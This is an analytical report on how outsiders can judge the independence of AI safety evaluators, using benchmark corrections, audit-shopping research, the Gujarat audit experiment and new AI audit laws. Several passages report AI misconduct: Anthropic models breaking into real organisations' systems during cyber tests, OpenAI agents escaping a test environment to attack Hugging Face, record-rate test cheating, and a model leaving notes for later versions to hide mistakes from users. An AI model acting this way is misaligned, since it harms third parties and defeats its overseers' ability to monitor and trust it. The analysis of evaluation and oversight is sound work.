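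Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. Reviewing a random sample should have given a fair estimate of the error rate from the start, so the earlier reviewers must have missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. Epoch had reported the errors they found, but the rest went undetected for about 19 months.

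Epoch AI found the errors itself and warned readers a month before it could fix them, which is good practice. It reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrections raised every model's score and left the rankings similar. The errors had made the models look worse at mathematics than they were.

The similar rankings matter because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see the solutions to all but 50 of the 300 problems it owned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. A model trained on the faulty solutions should have lost ground to its rivals once Epoch corrected them. No such shift is apparent, which is mild evidence that the errors had not favoured OpenAI.

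### Tests that reached real systems

Irregular is a firm that helps Anthropic test how well its models can hack. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests in Irregular's environment. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

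Both companies believed that the test was sealed, and neither noticed from April until late July that it was not. Anthropic began to check its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It identified all three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not detected anything.

Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10,000 would have missed them all nearly two times in three. An evaluator can therefore honestly report that it read thousands of transcripts and saw nothing wrong, even if someone soon finds a serious incident in the ones it didn't read.

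Anthropic blamed both itself and Irregular. But it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is the more comfortable reading for a company that sells the models. The evidence for that reading is mixed. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an outside review, which would give readers a judgement from someone who had not run the tests.

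### The Hugging Face attack and METR's June report

The attack on Hugging Face began 15 days after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so that evaluation is an obvious candidate for a clean report that later proved wrong. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the agents in the attack were running a version of Sol without its guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

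The attack does not affect METR's judgement that Sol fell short of OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, because breaking into another company is a different ability. It seems to support METR's finding that Sol cheated at a record rate, since the agents were trying to learn how their own test was scored. But METR had also been reassured by OpenAI's ability to catch Sol's misbehaviour. That reassurance now looks less justified, because OpenAI did not recognise its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.

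Apollo Research and other evaluators blame the way developers use outside testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". On this view, an evaluator that sees only the finished model will miss what happens during training and inside the company. 24 Ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë për të hetuar*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that safety researchers, including some from Apollo, believe embedded evaluators monitoring OpenAI's tests could have averted the attack. It also says OpenAI found that Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users. A test of the final version might have missed this.

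The argument is strong on what a final test cannot cover. An evaluator with access only to the released version of Sol could not have seen a swarm of unrestricted agents escape from OpenAI's test environment. METR had made the general point in a January 2025 post explaining why testing before release was inadequate for managing AI risk.

It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider and still missed the attack while it was happening. A small outside team would have had to be watching the right runs at the time. METR's June test also suggests that late testing can reveal a tendency to cheat, even if it can't show where that tendency will do harm. Apollo also has an interest here, because its business would grow if developers invited evaluators in earlier.

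### Skill, scope and candour

A clean report can later prove wrong because the evaluator missed a problem, did not examine the area where it lay, or knew about it and kept quiet. Only the last is direct evidence that the evaluator serves the developer.

When a clean report later proves wrong, an outsider can first check whether the evaluator tested the version of the model in which the problem appeared, with the same safeguards and in the same kind of use. If it did not, the evaluation missed the problem because of its scope. The outsider can then ask who set that scope, since the evaluator may have avoided the subject on purpose. If the problem was within scope, someone has to see the evaluator's working files to learn whether its staff noticed it. Outsiders rarely can, so they often won't be able to tell whether the evaluator lacked skill or candour.

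| Case | Who found the problem | How soon they published | What had gone wrong | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's penalty | Not disclosed | Note on the day of the fix, explanation after 17 days | Strong models' time horizons too high | Skill |
| FrontierMath | Epoch | Warning a month before the corrected set | All models' scores too low | Skill |
| Tests with Irregular | Anthropic | 6 days after identifying the incidents | Both companies thought the tests were sealed | Skill, shared with Anthropic |
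| Hugging Face attack after METR's June report | OpenAI | 1 day after identifying its agents | METR put some trust in OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour | Mostly scope |

None of these cases suggests that an evaluator concealed what it knew. This is only weak reassurance, because somebody chose to make these errors public.

Many events that would contradict a reassuring report may stay private. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI may dispute that number, but if it is even roughly right, an outsider who checked evaluators' reports against known incidents would miss most of the relevant ones. Public registers help with the incidents that do emerge. For example, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that includes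 the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

### Why a count of corrections misleads

An evaluator publishes a correction only if it makes an error, finds it and admits it. Suppose evaluator A makes 10 errors, finds 8 and corrects all 8. Evaluator B makes 30, finds 10 and corrects 2. Anyone who preferred evaluators with fewer corrections would choose B, even though B left 28 errors uncorrected and A left only 2.

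An evaluator's openness also increases its number of corrections. Outsiders can find mistakes in METR's curves because METR publishes its data, but they have nothing to check when an evaluator releases only its conclusions.

Outsiders could estimate how many errors remain by comparing two separate reviews of the same work. If the evaluator's review finds 20 errors, an outsider's finds 15 and 10 appear in both, the total is probably about 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The reviews have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. This method assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot. If both sets of reviewers miss the subtle errors, as FrontierMath shows can happen, their findings will largely match and the estimate will be too low.

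### The direction of the errors

An honest evaluator should make mistakes that help developers about as often as mistakes that hurt them. A biased one will tend to double-check results that would upset a developer and accept the convenient ones, so most of its remaining errors will favour the developer.

Suppose outsiders find ten errors in an evaluator's reports, and nine had favoured the developer. If each error were equally likely to fall either way, the chance of at least nine would be:

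(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

If an honest evaluator's errors are equally likely to favour developers or not, at least nine of ten will favour developers about 1 percent of the time. At least seven of ten will do so 17 percent of the time, so that result is only weak evidence of bias. If we assume that 1 evaluator in 10 is biased and that 80 percent of a biased evaluator's errors favour developers, exactly nine of ten is about 27 times as likely from a biased evaluator as from an honest one. That result would raise the probability of bias from 10 to 75 percent.

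Whether an error favours the developer depends on the claim being tested. A score that is too low hurts a developer advertising its model's skill at mathematics, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it helps the developer argue that the model is safe. For each claim, outsiders should decide which kind of error favours the developer before they know whether the scores were too high or too low.

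Errors also have to be independent. METR's penalty lowered nearly every model's 80 percent time horizon (the length of task it completes four times in five), but this was one mistake and should count once. Some kinds of mistake almost always move scores in the same direction, even if the evaluator is unbiased. A wrong solution in FrontierMath's files nearly always caused a correct answer to be marked as a failure, so these errors lowered scores whether or not Epoch had any bias. The test works best on matters of judgement, such as which attempts to discard, where to set a threshold or how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

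The greatest difficulty is that people don't look equally hard for both kinds of error. A developer that reviews a draft will complain about mistakes that hurt it and may say nothing about those that help. Suppose that people find 80 percent of the errors that hurt the developer but only 20 percent of those that favour it, and that two evaluators make 50 errors each:

| | Honest evaluator | Biased evaluator |
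|---|---|---|
| Errors favouring the developer | 25 | 40 |
| Errors hurting the developer | 25 | 10 |
| Favouring errors that people find | 5 | 8 |
| Hurting errors that people find | 20 | 8 |

The biased evaluator's known errors are evenly split, while the honest one's make it seem hostile to developers. A record in which nine of ten known errors favour the developer is therefore stronger evidence of bias than the simple calculation implies, but an even split doesn't clear the evaluator. Reviewers can avoid the problem by checking a random sample of the work or all of it, as Epoch did when it reviewed its whole benchmark.

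Outsiders can't yet apply the test to any one evaluator with confidence. If an evaluator has made only four errors, all four would favour the developer by chance 6 percent of the time. The known corrections by METR and Epoch are too few and too mechanical to show a pattern.

### How evaluators could hide their errors

An evaluator can replace a wrong number on its website without saying so. METR could easily have done this in March, because it updates its page of time horizons whenever it measures a new model, but it added a dated line to the log instead. Anthropic also disclosed a much smaller correction, noting on 3 August that it had corrected the name of a test in its post about the three incidents. Outsiders can detect silent edits by saving each report on the day it appears and comparing it with later versions.

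An evaluator could also hide an embarrassing mistake by fixing it in a new version that adds tasks, since readers couldn't tell how much of the change in results came from the fix. Legitimate updates can make results harder to compare too. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours. METR made the March correction separately and keeps the earlier version's results available. Epoch released its corrections as a second version, but it listed how many problems it had changed or removed and kept the first version online. An evaluator that has to make a correction alongside other changes can publish the same model's result with only the correction applied.

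Evaluators can also word their conclusions so that nothing could contradict them. "We found no evidence of deception in the transcripts we examined" remains true whatever the model does next. An outsider can allow for this by counting only conclusions that later events could refute:

failure rate = conclusions later proved wrong ÷ conclusions specific enough to be proved wrong

Suppose evaluators C and D each publish 20 conclusions. Only 2 of C's are specific enough to be proved wrong, and neither fails. Fifteen of D's are specific enough, and 3 fail. D's failure rate is 20 percent and C's is zero, but C's rate rests on only two conclusions, so it is almost no evidence of C's reliability. Readers should see both the number of failures and the number of conclusions that could have failed.

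Apollo's pilot at OpenAI makes it fairly hard to explain away a clean report that later proves wrong. A single incident could disprove its claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess, according to Mowshowitz. But if an incident occurred a week after the agreed period ended, Apollo could correctly reply that its report had not covered it. Outsiders could then ask whether Apollo had warned that its conclusion might not last, and whether it published an update once the incident became known.

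## How developers choose, keep and drop evaluators

An evaluator can have fair contracts, publish everything and correct its own mistakes, and the public may still get a distorted picture if developers hired it because it rarely raises an alarm. This can happen without any dishonesty, because competent evaluators disagree about how much danger justifies a warning, and a developer that can choose among them will tend to end up with the one least inclined to warn.

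### Three honest evaluators

Suppose three evaluators use the same test, which scores a model's danger from 1 to 100. All three measure accurately and publish every result. They differ only in the score above which they call a model dangerous: 60 for the strict evaluator, 80 for the middle one and 90 for the lenient one. Given 100 models, one at each score, they would call 40, 20 and 10 of them dangerous.

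If each model's evaluator were picked at random, about 23 of every 100 models would get adverse findings. If developers picked the evaluators and knew their thresholds, they would all hire the lenient one, and 10 models would get adverse findings. The 30 models that scored between 61 and 90 would get clean reports, although the strict evaluator would have called them all dangerous.

The effect doesn't depend on developers knowing the thresholds. Suppose each developer keeps its evaluator after a clean report and switches at random to one of the other two after an adverse one. The strict evaluator then loses clients four times as often as the lenient one. In the long run, each evaluator's share of the work is inversely proportional to its rate of adverse findings (r):

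share of evaluator i = (1/rᵢ) ÷ (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃)

| How the work is allocated | Strict | Middle | Lenient | Adverse findings per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | 33% | 33% | 33% | 23 |
| Developers switch after an adverse finding | 14% | 29% | 57% | 17 |
| The same, after the strict evaluator closes for lack of work | – | 33% | 67% | 13 |
| Developers know the thresholds | – | – | 100% | 10 |

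No evaluator changes its standards in any of these cases, so an outsider who examined the lenient evaluator would find the same honest rate of 10 percent each time. The distortion appears only in how developers divide the work among evaluators.

### Evidence from company audits

The counterpart in company audits is opinion shopping, in which a company changes auditors to get a more favorable opinion. For a long time, American researchers doubted that it worked. They compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first and found no general improvement.

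Comparing audit warnings before and after companies change auditors can mislead. Suppose 100 struggling companies switch. The old auditors warned about 40 of them last year, and the new ones warn about 40 this year, so switching seems not to have helped them. But if the companies' finances have worsened, the old auditors might have warned about 60 this year, in which case switching spared 20 companies a warning.

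The accounting scholar Clive Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used data on British companies that changed auditors and companies that didn't to predict what opinion each would have received if it had done the opposite. He found that the companies did shop successfully for opinions. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies between 1996 and 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals.

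These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others. Companies may have waited to see what their auditor would say, wanted to give a new auditor less time to find problems, or needed longer to find a compliant one. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, were less likely to approve these dismissals. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave, though Lennox could not tell whether they resigned or managers pushed them out.

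This evidence all rests on statistical predictions of opinions that nobody issued. Still, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies and also found that companies successfully shopped for opinions between audit firms, though not between partners of the same firm.

A more favorable opinion after a switch may also be more accurate. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved between offices of one audit firm and then received more favorable going-concern opinions. The researchers concluded that these companies mostly wanted to bring out better information, often by moving to a larger office with relevant expertise. Similarly, the strict evaluator in the example above may be wrong about where danger begins.

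Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, studied auditors from the six largest firms who issued such reports between 1988 and 1999. Audit committees protected these auditors from dismissal more effectively when their members were more independent, knew more about corporate governance and owned less of the company's stock. A later study, *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and dismissals after going-concern reports, so not every kind of expertise seems to help.

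For AI, this suggests asking who at the developer can end an evaluator's engagement. An evaluator that criticises a model is probably less likely to be dropped if directors with little to gain from a release make that decision than if the model's managers do.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of changing who picks the assessor comes from pollution control. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced annual environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator.

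Many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict: no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip an auditor of its certificate for false reporting.

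Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They placed 233 plants at random in a new system with these features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
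- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks (a "back-check").
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

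| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Gap between auditors' average readings and the back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

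Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. An outsider could not have sorted Gujarat's auditors into honest and dishonest firms, because the same firm could be either, depending on who chose it, paid it and checked its work.

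Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

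The experiment can't show which feature caused the effect, since the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features depend on each other. Back-checks alone would be a weak incentive if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

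Unlike the three in the example, who were sincere, the Gujarat auditors invented readings. Letting clients choose their assessors can therefore both give more work to those who are already lenient and give the others a reason to become lenient.

### Would bunching expose AI evaluators?

Bunching is the clustering of reported values just below a legal limit. Pollution varies partly at random, so honestly reported readings should fall on both sides of the limit, without a sudden cluster just below it. In Gujarat, nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell in the narrow range just below the limit.

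Bunching alone doesn't prove cheating, because plants might spend just enough on pollution control to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants narrowly meet. Duflo and colleagues could reject both explanations only because the back-check readings did not bunch.

The same test doesn't yet work for most AI capability thresholds. Developers describe many of them in words, such as whether a model could give meaningful help to an attacker, and the test needs numbers that can cluster just below a limit. Anthropic's threshold for research running twice as fast is numerical, but METR's figure of 1.97 is only one value. If estimates close to the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, the first five would all fall below it by chance about 3 percent of the time (1 in 32), so it would take roughly five estimates at least, all below the limit, to raise suspicion.

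Even five estimates below the threshold would be ambiguous. Because models keep improving, honest estimates could rise through values such as 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 1.97 before crossing it. A developer might also deliberately keep a model's abilities below the threshold, which is the threshold's purpose.

A back-check would be more informative than a larger sample. The developer could store the exact version of each model that an evaluator tested, and a second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests with the same tools and instructions. This is easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a stored model, unlike a plant's emissions, doesn't change between visits. Pooling results across developers would also help if several of them adopted the same numerical threshold.

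### What outsiders can see of selection

American companies must promptly tell the financial regulator when they change auditors. According to Lennox, they must also disclose any disagreements with the old auditor, and any qualified opinions it gave, over the previous two years. When Lennox wrote, British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change. AI developers have no comparable duty, so outsiders have to work out which evaluators a developer used again from launch documents and evaluators' lists of reports.

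The best-known evaluators have kept working with developers after criticizing them. OpenAI let METR test its monitoring system within weeks of the June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and worked with it again in November. UK AISI was reporting on GPT-6 Astra a month after its August findings. Anthropic gave METR more access after several critical reviews.

This is evidence against the crudest kind of retaliation, but it comes from organisations that a developer would be embarrassed to drop. When a developer stops contacting a small evaluator, or rejects any evaluator because of its reputation, there is no public trace. Confidentiality terms may also stop the evaluator from explaining what happened.

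With a list of engagements, outsiders could compare how often developers re-engage evaluators after clean reports and after adverse ones. Suppose developers re-engage 9 of 10 evaluators after a clean report and 4 of 10 after an adverse one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time, so the gap would be suggestive but not conclusive.

The count should include only cases in which the developer later released another model with the same kind of risk to test, and should leave out evaluators that withdrew voluntarily. It should also record whether a returning evaluator kept its access, because a developer could appear loyal to a critic while moving it to a smaller and safer question.

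### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A developer can also keep its evaluator but remove the employees who help it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, its contact for the Hugging Face investigators; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that case; and Jasmine Wang.

The three went public on 8 October. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

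KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report from NPR, gives the other two accounts. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up.

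CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied the next day, saying an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, and told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep working with outside researchers and preserve its ability to monitor models.

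OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, and there is only the researchers' word for what managers told them. METR declined to comment. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee might break a rule on confidential information by being too frank with an evaluator. The dispute would then be about whether the rule was reasonable and whether OpenAI enforced it evenly, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle either question.

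The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's agreement with METR in November is evidence against this, although it granted only narrow access. The researchers also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would learn less from interviews, even though their contracts and published records would stay the same. Nobody outside OpenAI has measured whether staff have become more guarded, but evaluators could report how many employees declined to talk to them.

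### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

If the problem is that developers choose their own evaluators, someone else could choose them. Kalkar and colleagues point to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

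*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay evaluators. Developers might contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the proposal estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the leading companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate evaluators after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would start the fund, so the evaluators' independence would depend largely on how free the nonprofit was from the Forum and its members.

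Kalkar and colleagues would require developers by law to pay into a fund that they have no role in governing. Qualified evaluators would bid with a written testing plan, and the fund would rotate work among them or hold a competition that didn't depend on price alone. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn no more for finding problems than for finding none, which would remove a reason to exaggerate.

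The main objection to choosing evaluators by lottery is that few organisations can test a frontier model well. Kalkar and colleagues themselves note that the criteria and institutions for certifying evaluators do not exist. A lottery that includes weak evaluators could leave the public worse informed than a developer's self-interested choice would.

Suppose three evaluators would find 90, 30 and 30 percent of the faults in a model. A developer hires the best one, which reports only 60 percent of what it finds to protect the relationship. Readers learn of 54 faults in every 100. If a fund instead assigns evaluators at random and all of them report everything, readers learn of 50 on average. If the fund first excludes one of the weak evaluators, the average rises to 60. Random assignment therefore helps only if it removes enough pressure on evaluators to make up for their lower average skill,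 and even a modest entry standard can determine whether it does.

A shortage of credible evaluators also makes it harder to shop for a favorable one, because a developer with only two or three to choose from has few alternatives after a bad report. Duflo and colleagues accept that assessors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but they note that American experience shows this isn't enough without regulation. And while testing is voluntary, a developer can always choose not to hire an evaluator.

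Evaluators need time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, which is another reason not to reassign them for every release. For auditors who need time to learn a company, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A fund could appoint an AI evaluator for a fixed term of perhaps three years, which would give it time to learn the company's systems. The developer could not renew the term, so a critical report would not endanger the evaluator's next contract there. Rotation is impossible when only one organisation can answer a specialised question, as with some tests for biological weapons. A fund could still pay that organisation and hire a second team to check part of its work, which takes fewer experts than repeating everything.

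Laws are starting to address evaluators' competence. Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, evaluators can earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use designated evaluators. A fund that assigns evaluation work could choose from those with the designation.

A system that assigns evaluators also needs a way to compel developers to cooperate. In Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, though some plants still didn't submit one. A developer in a voluntary fund could avoid an assigned evaluator by leaving the fund, or accept the evaluator but withhold the records it needed. If Illinois lets developers choose their own auditors when its yearly audits begin, it will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

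## What outsiders can track and how to combine it

Anyone who wants to judge an evaluator today has to gather evidence from documents written for other purposes. The table shows where to look for each indicator. The estimates of work are rough and assume one person who already knows the field.

| Indicator | Public source | Do the data exist now? | Work to track | What an evaluator would give up to fake it |
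|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and other business | Funding statements, nonprofits' tax filings, developers' announcements | For most nonprofits, rarely for companies | A few hours per evaluator each year | The money, or its legal safety if it files a false return |
| Access and control over the text | Evaluators' reports, AEF-1 disclosures, developers' announcements | For some engagements | An hour or two per report | Very little, if readers accept boilerplate |
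| Rate of adverse findings | Evaluators' reports | Yes, but too few | Half a day per report | Little for trivial findings, a developer's goodwill for serious ones |
| Share of engagements published | A register of engagements or, until one exists, system cards | No | Minutes per entry with a register, days of searching without one | Nothing, while nobody can see what it left out |
| Disagreement with the developer | Developers' system cards and risk reports, compared with evaluators' reviews | Mostly for METR and Anthropic | One or two days per pair of documents | Little on wording, goodwill on claims that a release depends on |
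| Corrections and their direction | Evaluators' update logs, saved copies of their reports | Partly | A day per correction | Little for trivial corrections, some reputation for serious ones |
| Clean reports that later prove wrong | Incident databases, developers' own disclosures | Partly | Several days per incident | Readers' interest, because only vague conclusions are safe |
| Re-engagement after criticism | System cards and launch posts | Partly | A few hours per model release | It can't fake this alone, but a developer could rehire it for a smaller job |

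One graduate student could read the terms, grade the findings and look for disagreements in about two days per report. Covering the ten engagements in the earlier tally of adverse findings would take about a month.

Financial data are the easiest to collect. American nonprofits must make their yearly tax return, Form 990, available to the public. The form lists service income and donations separately, so an outsider can check an evaluator's claim that it earns little from contracts. But the form has large gaps. The public copy usually omits donors' names, and donated services don't count as revenue, so free model access may not appear. Returns can also come out almost a year after the period they cover. Commercial evaluators such as Faculty and Goodfire don't file one.

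System cards can reveal outside tests that an evaluator never reported. If the evaluator published a harsh finding and the card omits it, that reflects badly on the developer and slightly well on the evaluator.

### What new laws will add

Illinois will give outsiders the most to track. Its SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and yearly audits of large developers start a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain every deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. This is the closest thing in AI to a company audit opinion, because the verdict has a set form and the developer can't keep it private.

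Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report must describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. An outsider could use these reports as a partial list of engagements, because they should mention evaluators whose results were never published.

The auditor checks only whether the developer obeyed the act and followed its own safety framework, so a developer that set itself lax danger thresholds could pass every year. The developer also hires and pays the auditor, although the payment can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill. Gujarat's plants hired and paid their own auditors too, with poor results.

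There will also be few Illinois audits. If eight developers are large enough to need one, outsiders will see eight verdicts a year. Comparing two auditors reliably could take about 80 engagements each, so even if those two split all the audits, the comparison would take 20 years.

California's two laws concern evaluators more than developers, and neither requires anyone to publish an audit. Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating evaluators. Designated evaluators must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any changes in their funding or governance that affect their independence. The first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation, so outsiders may have to wait until 2029. Such reports often become public, but the law doesn't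 require anyone to publish them.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. The registry will list each auditor's name, its certifications, the laws under which it audits and its procedures, minus trade secrets, but not its clients or engagements (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Outsiders would learn far more from two other records that AB 1405 requires. Every audit report must describe the gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, but the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited. The agency must keep reports of misconduct by auditors and share them with other agencies as needed, but these are not on the list of what it must publish. The law covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably excludes most of the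 testing that METR and UK AISI do, which looks for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it that year. Companies that sign send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models and normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators. They publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

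Kalkar and colleagues describe two federal proposals that were pending in October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, also provides for assessments twice a year, but CAISI would license the evaluators. Either would double the number of verdicts per developer compared with Illinois.

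The discussion draft might also deprive outsiders of some evidence. It would override some state laws on AI, and if Illinois' act were one of them, the published audits could disappear. It would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. More than half of the cases Rajgopal and colleagues used to test audit proxies came from investors' lawsuits against auditors, and researchers could hardly repeat that work for AI evaluators if nobody could sue the evaluators for carelessness.

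Audit proxies depend on four conditions, and the table checks each of the rules already in place against them.

| Condition | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome verdicts become public | Yes, with redactions | No | No | Partly, in summaries |
| Outsiders know every client | Nearly, since all large developers need a yearly audit | No | No, only the auditors | Partly, through the list of signatories |
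| Later events can contradict a verdict | Partly, since developers must report serious incidents to the state | No | No | Partly, since signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| A regulator inspects evaluators' work | No | Only to decide whether to suspend a designation | Only after a complaint | No, but the AI Office can test models itself |

Illinois comes closest but lacks inspection. The attorney general can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that would license or approve the auditors. Incident reports are a weaker check on AI auditors than bankruptcies are on company auditors. Starting in January 2027, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney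 general, so outsiders will learn of an incident only if the state or the developer announces it.

Some of these laws also give developers another reason to look for a lenient evaluator, because a clean verdict can help them in court. Under SB 813, a company sued over harm from its AI can point to an audit as relevant evidence, though not as conclusive proof. Connecticut will let up to five approved evaluators take part in a pilot programme, and companies that pass can get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

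### Weighing one signal against another

Outsiders will have to combine indicators that point in different directions. Adding up points for each is arbitrary, because a signed funding statement and a public fight over a model's release don't deserve the same weight. A signal should count according to how much likelier it is to come from an evaluator that serves the public than from one that serves developers:

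odds after = odds before × P(signal, if it serves the public) ÷ P(signal, if it serves developers)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the signal is not evidence either way, a ratio above 1 is evidence in the evaluator's favour, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

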